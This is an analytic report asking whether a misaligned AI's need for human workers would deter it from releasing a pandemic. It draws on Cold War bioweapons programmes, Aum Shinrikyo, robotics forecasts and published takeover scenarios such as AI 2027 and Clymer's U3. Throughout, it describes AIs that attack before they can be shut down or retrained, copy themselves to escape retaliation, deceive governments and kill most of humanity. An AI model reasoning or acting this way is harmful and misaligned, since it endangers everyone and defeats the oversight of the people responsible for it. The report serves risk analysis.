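A government considering whether to release a contagious disease is in roughly the same position as an AI that needs human workers, because both depend on people the disease could reach and must judge whether those people would be spared. The United States and the Soviet Union both ran biological weapons programmes during the Cold War, and their records are a rough test of whether this shared vulnerability restrains anyone. A government may still build such a weapon even if it has strong reasons never to use it.

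### The American review of 1969

The United States began its biological weapons programme during the Second World War. By the 1960s its weapons relied mainly on agents such as anthrax, which infect the people exposed to them but, like a poison, do not spread readily from person to person.

Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for an immediate review of the programme, according to the State Department's list of the documents that followed, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969) set out the case for and against keeping lethal biological weapons. The first argument against them was that nobody could be certain of controlling the area they affected. The paper also noted that some diseases could spread beyond the people first infected.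 But according to a footnote, tests so far suggested that control was possible except in a strategic attack.

The officials' other reasons had little to do with infection. They thought the United States didn't need lethal biological weapons to deter an enemy from using them, and that keeping them would limit its freedom in arms control talks. The arguments for keeping the weapons were that they might deter somebody, that the country could not rebuild them within the likely warning time, and that they were cheap. The biological programme cost about $36 million a year, roughly a fifth of the $172 million proposed for chemical warfare, which included tear gas and herbicides. Expense therefore can't explain why the United States ended the programme.

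Military usefulness explains much more. At a White House meeting on 30 October, Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, summarised the case against the weapons, according to the National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). The argument was that they were poor for retaliation, because it took time to detect an attack, deliver a counterattack and wait for the victims to fall ill, and that nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, doubted that the military would choose them except in rare circumstances. He thought a chemical agent that disabled people temporarily would be more useful than a biological one, partly because the chemical agent was not contagious.

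The risk of an epidemic spreading too far came up only briefly at that meeting. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave Western Europe as an example of a place where the United States might want biological as well as nuclear weapons. Kissinger asked whether they could be sure that an epidemic there would not spread to Eastern Europe. Vannoy replied that "the population could be prepared" and moved on to flexible response. The minutes do not record which population he meant or how anyone would prepare it, and nobody in that exchange asked whether the disease might cross the Atlantic.

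Vannoy's answer conflicted with what the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group reported eleven days later. The group wrote that no effective protection existed against a large biological attack, and that no nation was known to have solved the problem. Admiral Vannoy may have meant something more limited. But he was a planner who wanted to keep a weapon, and he addressed the danger of its spread in five words without anyone at the meeting pressing him.

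At the full National Security Council meeting on 18 November, Laird argued that biological weapons, unlike chemical ones, had no deterrent quality and that the country should renounce them, according to minutes reprinted in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014). A week later President Richard Nixon renounced them, saying they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics.

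Nixon's statement is the clearest official expression of the fear that a weapon that replicates would get out of control. The statement also served public relations, which Nixon had called very important at the meeting. The kind of agents the United States had favoured were the least likely to cause a global epidemic, so this fear alone can hardly explain the decision to give up all of them. The law also explains little, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of both chemical and biological weapons in war, and the United States, which had not yet ratified it, kept its chemical weapons.

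Another reason came from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised Kissinger. He argued that a country with nuclear weapons gains little from biological ones, and that by developing them it shows poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Everyone at the October meeting agreed that a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones. The United States thus gave up a weapon that it found hard to control, expected to be of little use and did not want its enemies to copy. Shared vulnerability contributed to the decision, but these records do not show whether it would have been enough by itself.

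### The Soviet expansion

American intelligence analysts expected the same vulnerability to restrain the Soviet Union. In a 1969 estimate, also reprinted by Mauroni, they judged it highly unlikely that Soviet leaders would use biological weapons in an initial strategic attack. They gave several reasons, including the risk to the Soviet population. Soviet civil defence had plans for mass immunisation, but the analysts did not think these would give meaningful protection.

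The same estimate mentions some evidence that Soviet front commanders could receive authority to use biological weapons if the enemy was forcing their armies to retreat. If so, Soviet planners expected to be less cautious when they were losing. An AI with a high hazard rate would be in a similar position.

The analysts were writing about the use of biological weapons, and no Soviet biological attack followed. But nothing in their reasoning suggested how much the Soviet Union was about to build. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that the Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before Moscow signed the treaty banning such weapons. The programme became the longest and largest of its kind, with some 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review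 in Strategic Studies Quarterly. In *Biohazard*, Alibek, a former senior official in the programme, recalls stockpiles of smallpox and plague near Moscow and other Russian cities. Both diseases can pass from person to person, smallpox readily.

Alibek writes that the stockpiles were for use against the United States and its Western allies. Leitenberg found that the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the United States apart from Alaska, so the targets would have had to be Europe, NATO forces around it, and China. That makes the choice of smallpox harder to understand, because the Soviet Union had long land borders with China and with its own allies in Europe. An epidemic in either place could have spread into the Soviet Union more easily than one across an ocean.

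Soviet leaders also had examples of infection reaching their own people. In the summer of 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, infecting ten people and killing three. Pyotr Burgasov, a Soviet general who had been deputy health minister, said decades later that a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea had caused the outbreak. Historians consider this plausible but unproven. Within months of the outbreak, the Central Committee approved an expansion of the biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and continued the programme.

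Leitenberg asks why the Soviet leadership did it, and against whom and in what circumstances it meant to use the weapons, but he doesn't claim to know. Several explanations are possible, and each would matter for an AI.

Mauroni thinks both superpowers developed chemical and biological weapons mainly to deter each other from using them. This fits the American programme, whose existence was public, better than the Soviet one after 1972. A weapon cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it, and Soviet leaders denied for two decades that their programme existed. Leitenberg reports that several Soviet factories stood ready to begin large-scale production in anticipation of a major war with the United States. That looks more like preparation for use than a plan to reveal the weapons in a crisis.

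A mistaken belief about the enemy may also have played a part. After November 1969, an American double agent passed on false messages that the United States was continuing a secret offensive programme. Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas suggested in their history that such messages may have led the Soviet Union to greatly expand its anthrax production, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that the disinformation had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both can be true, since the disinformation might have increased anthrax production without causing the Soviet Union to break the treaty. The surviving Central Committee documents begin in 1986 and do not mention the matter.

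Soviet leaders may also have thought they could protect their own side. They had a smallpox vaccine, troops with protective equipment and a state that could order vaccination. Countries stopped vaccinating after health authorities declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, so a government with its own vaccine stock would have had an advantage over its enemies. The Aralsk outbreak may have encouraged this belief, because mass vaccination and quarantine stopped it after ten cases. However, vaccinating a continent during a nuclear war would have been much harder than vaccinating Aralsk in peacetime.

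Leitenberg describes the people who kept the programme going as a small group of senior scientists, military officers and arms industry officials. They were not necessarily weighing the country's survival. Military officials habitually lied to Mikhail Gorbachev and other leaders about what they were doing. A population's vulnerability can restrain a decision only if someone who cares about the population helps make the decision and has accurate information.

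### Why so few attacks

Japan's army attacked Chinese towns with plague and cholera in the early 1940s, and the attacks seem to have infected its own troops too. Historians often cite a captured Japanese soldier who said that more than 1,700 of them died in 1942 after entering an area their own side had contaminated, though the figure rests mostly on his word. Japan continued its biological weapons programme until its defeat in 1945. American officials overlooked these attacks in 1969 when they wrote that, as far as was known, nobody had used biological weapons in modern times.

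Historians and strategists usually attribute the small number of attacks to some combination of the weapons' unreliable and slow effects, moral revulsion, fear of retaliation and the availability of better weapons. The danger to the attacker is another reason, but it is hard to separate from the others. A general who calls a weapon unpredictable may mean that it could infect his own troops, or only that it might not infect the enemy's.

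The absence of a Soviet attack is also weak evidence of what Soviet leaders would have done while losing a war. According to Leitenberg, the factories were held in reserve for a major war with the United States, which never came. The thought of an epidemic at home may have restrained Soviet leaders, but they never had to decide in the circumstances they had planned for.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group led by Shoko Asahara, came closer to acting without ordinary self-interest. It had about 10,000 members in Japan and many more in Russia. After all 25 of its candidates lost in the parliamentary election of February 1990, it tried repeatedly to attack people with botulinum toxin and later anthrax. None of these attempts is known to have killed anyone. Neither agent spreads readily between people, but members also travelled to Zaire in 1992, reportedly hoping to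 obtain the Ebola virus, which is contagious.

Asahara taught that a catastrophic war was coming and that his followers would survive it. He also taught that killing could benefit the victims by sending their souls to a better rebirth. For people who believe this, mass death could be part of the goal, and they have less reason to fear the collapse of the society that feeds them, because they expect it anyway and expect to end up better off.

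Despite its beliefs, Aum still showed some concern for its own members. In April 1990 it gathered more than a thousand followers on the island of Ishigaki, about 2,000 kilometres from Tokyo. According to later accounts, one purpose was to keep them away from an attack planned for the capital. That distance might protect followers from a toxin, but it would do much less against a contagious disease, which air passengers could carry to the island.

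In its best-known attack, on 20 March 1995, the group used a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. Asahara expected the police to raid the group's buildings and apparently meant the attack to distract them. The police raided on 22 March and arrested him in May. Aum was far from ready for the war it had prophesied, but it attacked because it thought its time was running out. In the worked model, an AI that knows its developers will soon shut it down would also attack before it is ready. Aum's fate shows how badly such an early attack can end for the attacker.

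### How far an AI resembles a government

These cases support the claim that dependence discourages use. American officials' first objection to contagious weapons was that they were hard to control, American analysts expected Soviet leaders to share that concern, and neither government is known to have released a contagious disease in war. Dependence did much less to stop governments from building the weapons. A misaligned AI might likewise prepare a self-spreading weapon as a threat, or because it believed it could protect the people it needed. Even if it never meant to use the weapon, it could have an accidental release like the one at Sverdlovsk. A weapon used deliberately can also spread further than intended. NotPetya, for example, reached Russian companies, which the Russian military presumably did not want.

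Everyone in the White House Situation Room could have caught smallpox and infected their children, so fear may explain some of the restraint that the minutes record as strategy. An AI cannot be infected. It would be restrained only by its calculations about its power supply and repair crews, so a mistake in them would matter more. It would also find it harder to protect the people it needed. A government can vaccinate a population openly as a public health measure, but an AI would have to rely on human doctors and officials who might ask what the vaccine was for.

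An AI might need far fewer people than a government, though. A government needs millions of taxpayers, soldiers and farmers, while an AI that wanted only to keep one data centre running might need a few hundred people. It could consider sheltering them, much as Vannoy imagined preparing a population, but they would still need outside support, as New York's grid operators did in 2020. A smaller group would be easier to protect, but a few deaths would be more likely to remove a skill nobody else has.

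Copying itself would protect an AI mainly against retaliation. Governments that considered biological attack had to fear nuclear weapons as well as disease, and they could not move their cities out of range. An AI with copies in several countries would be much harder to punish, but no safer from a pandemic that reached the workers it depends on in all of those countries. Some of the governments' restraint may have come from the threat of retaliation, and an AI with such copies would not have that reason for restraint.

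The American example is most misleading as a guide to AI because Nixon had an alternative. He could give up biological weapons with very little loss because he had nuclear ones. A misaligned AI that is about to be retrained may have no other way to use force, which makes it more like a Soviet commander in retreat or Asahara in March 1995. Offering the AI a tolerable future without any attack could give it an alternative, as nuclear weapons did for Nixon, provided the AI believed the offer.

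Nixon's review also took more than six months and involved several departments, the intelligence agencies and outside scientists. The people involved had time to ask whether an epidemic would stop at a border, even if they answered the question poorly. An AI could decide whether to use a contagious weapon in seconds, without consulting anyone who had a reason to doubt its plan.

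## Forecasts of when AI could do without human workers

Forecasters disagree by decades about when robots could take over the jobs that keep AI running. The date affects how much an AI would risk by releasing a pandemic or malware early. In the worked model, at a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, suppose the path to self-sufficiency takes fifty years instead of ten. The best time for a release would then be only slightly earlier, at about 4 years instead of 4.8, but the AI's chance of sustaining itself would fall from 49% to about 10%.

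### What self-sufficiency requires

In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone that she hopes is harder to argue about than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI): a population of AI systems that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition includes the chips the AIs would need, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. The AI population could grow for a while by making its software more efficient, but after that it would have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers and chips, and build new data centres and power stations.

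The milestone therefore depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI might know how to run a power station and still fail Cotra's test because its owners never gave it the robots to do the work. She expects this gap between ability and equipment to last a couple of years at most, since AI companies and chip makers would hurry to automate their own work.

Cotra treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for AI to kill everyone, because AIs that did so earlier would destroy themselves too. Strictly, AIs would need self-sufficiency to survive human extinction, not to cause it. Cotra also warns that AI systems might take control of the world while people still did key physical jobs, and might manipulate or coerce people into building what the AIs lacked.

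In January 2026 she thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She wrote that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AIs could probably keep growing for centuries.

A later post in Planned Obsolescence divides progress into stages by asking what would happen to an industry's output if all its people vanished. At "adequacy", the machines would still produce something, however little. At "parity", losing the people would do less damage than losing the AIs. At "supremacy", output would rise without people. Cotra thinks no major industry has ever reached adequacy, though AI research may be close. She expects AI research to go from adequacy to supremacy in about three years, and chip and power production to follow as companies install AI and build machines for it to operate.

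Adequacy would not be enough for survival, because an industry could run without people and still shrink until it stopped. Suppose, using invented production figures, that a year's chip output today equals half of all the chips in use, and that AIs working alone could produce 5% of that output. They would replace 2.5% of their chips each year but lose about 9%, at the failure rate Meta recorded for Llama 3.

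### Two forecasts

In 2026, Asterisk arranged a debate between Cotra of METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra repeated that self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he thought there was a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

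Lee expects ten to twenty years to pass between the first humanoid robot that can do what a person can and a world with 100 million or a billion affordable ones. He doesn't think anyone has built the first one yet. He bases his forecast on earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's wheeled delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, although he doesn't think they needed any major breakthrough. Waymo already has self-driving cars but will still need years to build enough of them and get permission to run them.

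Cotra's forecast assumes large gains in AI's general intelligence and simultaneous efforts to automate physical and software work. Lee's examples provide little evidence about how fast robots would spread if the AI controlling them could learn a new job in a day, but better evidence about the factories, permits and repair shops that even a very good robot would need.

### Hands or control

Today's humanoid robots are not very useful, and Cotra suspects this is mostly because of poor control. If so, better AI could quickly make the existing machines useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands. He says a robot can dance fairly easily, but picking something up without crushing it is hard because it requires exactly the right force.

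The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has built humanoids since 1992, supports Lee's side in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He argues that dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a Swedish laboratory, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

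Companies such as Tesla and Figure train their robots largely on videos of people at work, which don't record touch. Brooks argues that computers learned to recognise speech and images because engineers already had good ways to capture and store sound and pictures, and that nobody has an equivalent for touch. He also says no robot hand with jointed fingers has yet been strong and durable enough for real industrial work. He expects the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

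Some replies accept that robot hands are crude but deny that this matters much. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks that feel nothing, and that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. In both cases, the person's skill made up for the crude tool. Clara Collier, who moderated the Asterisk debate, mentioned another reply, that robots could add infrared to their pressure sensors, much as self-driving cars add radar to their cameras.

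In September 2025, Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, published a set of household challenges for robots. He thought at the time that home robots were fifteen years away. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that robots beat them within months. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the robotics company's account of its own attempt, describes robots with simple grippers unlocking a door with a key, washing a greasy pan and making a peanut butter sandwich. The company completed the hardest task in three of the five categories, and most tasks needed less than nine hours of new training data. Its robot could not turn a shirt sleeve the right way out because the gripper was too wide to fit inside, and it needed a metal tool to peel an orange.

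These results count against the view that ordinary chores require human-like hands. They are weaker evidence that a robot could look after a power station. The average success rate was 52%, though the company had not tried to maximize it. A robot that succeeded at each step 52% of the time would complete a ten-step repair without a mistake about once in 700 attempts. It could often try again, but a failed attempt at repairing a turbine bearing has much worse consequences than a failed attempt at making a sandwich.

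People could also make the work easier for robots. Lee agrees that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if somebody redesigned the world's machines, perhaps with bigger knobs. Binder suggests attaching tools directly to robot arms. But an AI that released a pathogen soon would have to repair the existing pumps, valves and server racks, which were designed for human fingers.

### Wear and repair

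A human body can work for decades if it gets food and rest. Lee contrasts this with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. He considers this gap at least as serious as the problem with hands.

Robot reliability matters more to an AI without human workers than to a factory owner. Suppose a robot works for L hours on average before it breaks, and another robot takes R hours to repair it. The fleet then spends a fraction R/L of its working time on repairs. With L = 100 and R = 20, that is a fifth. If R is larger than L, the fleet will run down however many robots it starts with. A factory owner can ignore this limit because human technicians do the repairs. Even a fleet within the limit would need spare parts and the factories that make them.

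AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoid robots, told Global Times that building a working prototype and setting up long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*).

Lee also doubts that profit will lead companies to automate fully. For most factory work, he says, a simpler machine fixed to the floor is cheaper and lasts longer, provided that a person brings it the parts. Companies would then automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire somebody for the rest. This seems to be a weakness in Cotra's forecast, which relies on companies wanting to finish the process. A misaligned AI, unlike its owners, would have a reason to automate the remainder. Cotra suggests watching for steps of that kind, and an expensive proposal to replace a few cheap workers who do the job adequately might be one.

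### How many robots exist, and what they do

Production of humanoid robots has risen fast. Fortune (2026) cites a count by the research firm Omdia of more than 13,000 shipped in 2025, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a somewhat higher figure. Estimates for the first half of 2026 vary more. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. The research firm IDC counted about 25,000, according to Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı*. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone. The estimates probably differ because they use different definitions of a humanoid.

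Counterpoint's count of humanoid robots shipped worldwide for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). China expects to make more than 100,000 in 2026, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, which also describes a company that built 5,000 personal robots in two weeks and sells them from about $3,000.

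Few of these robots do work that an AI would need. The percentages below are Counterpoint's for the first half of 2026, and multiplying them by its total of 22,000 robots gives the counts.

| Use | Share of shipments | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, performance, research and producing training data | Over 60% | Over 13,000 |
| Serving and guiding visitors and customers | About 19% | About 4,200 |
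| Manufacturing | 13% | About 2,900 |
| Warehouses and logistics | 5% | About 1,100 |

Even the 4,000 or so robots in factories and warehouses are mostly there for trials. Vedomosti reported in December that industrial use still consisted mainly of experimental projects, and that analysts expected it to pick up in the first half of 2027. Some robots have regular jobs, including those that the Chinese company Galbot operates in pharmacies. The share doing industrial work has risen since April, when IDC (2026) put more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

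Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of humanoid robot shipments in China in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). IDC now expects 750,000 shipments worldwide in 2030, 50% more than it previously predicted. If the world makes about 50,000 humanoids in 2026, production would have to almost double every year to reach IDC's figure.

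Cotra asked Lee whether one should simply extend such a trend if the robots were as good as human bodies. At one doubling a year from 50,000, the total built by the end of 2036 would be

50,000 × (2^11 − 1) ≈ 102 million.

That is the lower end of the range Lee mentioned, reached in the year of Cotra's forecast. Lee accepts that costs and output become predictable once a product is spreading. But he objects that it is hard to predict when robots will be durable enough to be economically viable, since a robot that had to go back to the factory after a week's work would not be.

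IDC's average price also fell from $37,000 to $29,600 in a year. Brooks, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), expects prices to stop falling much sooner than they did for computer chips, because a machine that lifts real loads cannot keep shrinking. He allows for perhaps a fourfold fall.

### How fast a robot industry could grow

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast physical output could grow if AI could do all human cognitive work and could therefore control robots well. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He replaces the workers with robots and chips, which the same industries can make, and calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow by reinvesting its output. Physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction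 time. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive would change the rate very little.

Getting started would take longer, because today's economy has few robots or the machine tools that make them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two, while robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

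These results support Cotra on the speed of expansion, but they assume an answer to the question about control. Binder also says that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could replace a worker who costs $30 an hour and pay for itself in six weeks. A robot that did a quarter as much work would take about 24 weeks, so if it wore out after six months, it would barely cover its price. Lee's doubts about durability therefore affect whether the boom would start.

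Binder's transition would also leave AI dependent on people for some time. He thinks more workers might move into factories during the boom. An AI that released a pathogen then would lose the people building its replacement workforce, and would have to continue with whatever they had finished. The annual doubling is for a complete industrial economy, which the AI wouldn't have.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

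Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a certain fault. Even if he overestimates the delay by a factor of two or three, most of the chips an AI started with could fail before the factories restarted.

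Cotra answers that companies may train AI on this tacit knowledge before anyone disappears, because automating the work would be profitable. Or AI may become so good at learning that it could start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. In the first case, an AI would have to wait until the training was done, because releasing a pathogen earlier could kill the people it needed to learn from. In the second, it could act earlier, but trial and error uses up wafers, chemicals and time, which would all be scarce.

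Cotra and Lee also disagree about how strong the incentive is. Cotra expects demand for AI chips to exceed what TSMC can supply, which would make it very profitable to build and run chip plants with fewer experts. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable but isn't sure that manual labour is what limits production. He assumes that chip plants have already automated most of their routine tasks, and that the remaining workers are there to fix breakdowns that require very specific knowledge. If he is right, a plant could look almost fully automated and still be far from able to run without people. At the Sydney data centre, for example, three people were too few to deal with the cooling failure.

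Collier raised the further difficulty that chips and power plants depend on thousands of other products, whose makers have less reason to train an AI on their trade. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robots. She expects the automation of physical work to follow the same pattern as that of mental work. Engineers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but they automated coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time by training AI on a very broad range of examples. If physical work doesn't follow this pattern, an AI might be able to make chips but not some obscure valve that the chip plant needs.

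### Routes that bypass ordinary robots

AI might become self-sufficient through tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, rather than through robots of steel and plastic. Cotra suggests that a superintelligent AI could direct people and robots in laboratories to develop these machines. She finds it hard to be confident that the probability of this is low, which is one reason her forecast is much earlier than Lee's.

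Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find a way to do without human workers eventually. He compares the problem with flight: people have built aircraft that outperform birds in some respects, but nobody can build one that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Human hands heal after a cut, and matching them may take a different kind of technology that needs decades to develop. There is little evidence for either view because no such machines exist. Until they do, an AI would still need the people and equipment in those laboratories.

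### How many people would be enough?

An AI that planned partial destruction would only need to keep enough human workers, rather than replace them all. Cotra asked Lee about an AI population that relied on a thousand unskilled people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed the AI's instructions. She imagined millions of robots doing most of the work and thousands of people filling the gaps. Lee agreed that AI could run a society by directing people's physical work a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. But he thought this would take tens of millions of people, and later said it might take anywhere from millions to hundreds of millions.

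Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and Lee did not object. They disagree about how far that number can fall. If it is 40 million now, automating 95% of the work would leave enough for 2 million people, and automating 99% would leave enough for 400,000. Reaching Cotra's figure of thousands would require automating about 99.99%.

The calculation assumes that people can divide their time freely between jobs, and Lee's main point is that they can't. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, somebody has to be there when that work comes up. The same applies to work on a telephone pole or in a crawl space under a building. Many workers would be idle most of the day but still indispensable, so automating 99% of the tasks could leave a need for far more than 1% of the workers.

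Binder is more optimistic. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That works in a peaceful economy where people can move and retrain, but less well after a disaster that has killed many of them and stopped flights.

The number of workers an AI needs matters because a pathogen would not spare them. If a pathogen killed 99% of humanity, about 80 million people would survive. If one in ten of them were healthy, within reach and willing to help, the AI would have 8 million workers. It would fail if it needed 40 million, but if it needed only 10,000, it would have 800 times as many as required, though it would also need people to supply their food.

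The skills of the workers an AI needs matter as much as their number, because it could not make a pathogen spare specialists. But if it could coach any healthy survivor through an earpiece, survivors would be nearly interchangeable, so it would have less reason to care whom the disease killed. Killing part of humanity could therefore become tempting well before AI was fully self-sufficient. Cotra adds that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of workers, it might manage with a small group of people who had been coerced or had chosen to help.

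Cotra suggests measuring how much AIs depend on human workers by mapping the whole chain of AI production, recording what people and machines do at each step, and tracking how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. Such a map would be more useful for judging when an AI's dependence would stop restraining it than a forecast of when AI will be fully self-sufficient.

### What would show either forecaster wrong

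Lee gave AI less than a 10% chance of becoming self-sufficient within twenty years, so his forecast would look bad if it did. Cotra thought self-sufficiency by 2036 was "more likely than not", which leaves plenty of room for a later date, so its absence by then would be weaker evidence against Cotra's forecast. Both named signs to look for in the next two or three years.

Cotra would forecast a later date if general-purpose robot control stagnated, or if automation did not take over more of the work of producing chips and power. She would also like a graph of how quickly robot hands are improving. Lee is watching the number of humanoids, their cost and how easy they are to repair. He would see a rapid rise in their number, even if the robots were mediocre, as a sign that he was wrong. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, that would suggest to him that people still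 had an essential role.

The figures for 2026 count somewhat against Lee by his own test. Cotra spoke of roughly 10,000 humanoids a year during the debate, and manufacturers now make several times that many. The evidence would be stronger if more of them were replacing workers. Manufacturing and logistics took 18% of new humanoids in the first half of 2026, and Counterpoint forecasts that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry will take 72% in 2027. If the share gets close to 72% and the robots are still at work a year later, Lee's figure of fifty years will look much too long.

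## Written scenarios of total and partial destruction

Cotra and Lee argued about when AI could do without human workers. People who write detailed takeover scenarios also have to decide what a misaligned AI would do until then, and their answers differ widely.

### An AI that waits for its robots

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast written as a story with two endings. In the "race" ending, an American company keeps using an AI it has reason to distrust, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. By December 2027, that AI's successor, Agent-5, could plausibly launch a coup, but it sticks to lobbying and office politics because people could probably still shut it down.

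Agent-5 gets its robots by persuading governments to build them. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is developing terrifying weapons, and Chinese AIs make the same argument about America in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones with few rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for the pay. Agent-5 directs them through phones and glasses as they build its factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

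The American and Chinese AIs then agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1, which serves both their goals and has no rival. It waits "unusually long (by human standards)" before turning on people, because it cares a great deal about succeeding reliably. By mid-2030, only a few niche industries still sell anything to the robot economy. Consensus-1 then kills most of humanity with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the few survivors.

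This story fits the dependence argument throughout. The AI leaves people alone while it needs them, and kills them once it no longer does and they are in the way of its factories and solar panels. It risks little by waiting, because it has absorbed its rival and won the trust of both governments. In the worked model, an AI with such a low hazard rate would also wait until it was almost certain to survive.

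The number of robots looks doubtful. If manufacturers ship about 50,000 humanoids in 2026, making a million a month by the end of 2028 would be 240 times that rate, and output would have to double roughly every three months. IDC expects 750,000 in all of 2030. The authors count robots of every kind and assume that superintelligent planners convert existing factories to make them. They also think it plausible that AI would advance up to five times more slowly than in the story. But slower robot production would not spoil this AI's plan, because the AI could wait longer.

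### An AI that cannot wait

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer imagines an AI called U3 that would have preferred a less violent path. But its rivals grow more capable every day, so it cannot wait for governments and companies to hand over power. It decides to wreck modern industry and rebuild faster than anyone else. A pandemic would also hurt the rival AIs, which need human workers too, and only U3 has prepared for it.

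U3 hides bases on every major continent and stocks them with AI hardware, batteries, excavators and manufacturing machines. It finds criminal groups and cult leaders it can easily manipulate and protects them from the disease in advance. It also tricks the United States and China into a war that uses up most of their long-range missiles.

After the release, U3's recruits come to the bases and make simple equipment such as radios, cameras and protective suits. When a fifth of the world's population is dead, U3 offers governments vaccines and disease-resistant crops in return for surrender. Russia accepts, while China and the United States ignore the offer. By January 2027 only 3% of humanity is alive. Most of the survivors are hungry and isolated, and U3's soldiers go from house to house collecting them. Robots do not outnumber human workers until 2031. U3 could then kill the remaining humans,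 but it has kept a little of its original morality and houses them under glass domes.

U3 therefore continues to need people for more than four years after the attack, so it plans to keep some of them. It accepts a risk that Consensus-1 avoids by waiting.

### An AI that makes people need it

Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also fears rivals, particularly military AIs on networks it can't reach. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable looks for a way to weaken human control while preserving the infrastructure it still needs. It decides that it doesn't need a disease that kills particular people, as long as it can choose whom to save.

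The disease Sable releases gives people cancer, and the authorities arrest a researcher who appears to be responsible. Every GPU in the world soon runs a smaller version of Sable that works out a treatment for each patient, while human researchers hurry to make it faster. Six months later, a tenth of humanity is dead. The shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation, and a year later, as the cancers return, factories begin making androids to replace the dead. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable learns how to redesign itself, becomes superintelligent and no longer needs people or their technology.

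Yudkowsky and Soares thus have an answer to the objection that a pathogen cannot spare turbine operators, because Sable can choose whom to treat even if the disease infects people indiscriminately. The patients also have a personal reason to keep the data centres running, since their treatment depends on Sable. In Clymer's story frightened workers hide in their basements, whereas Sable's turbine operators would have to go to work to keep receiving treatment.

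### RAND's four requirements

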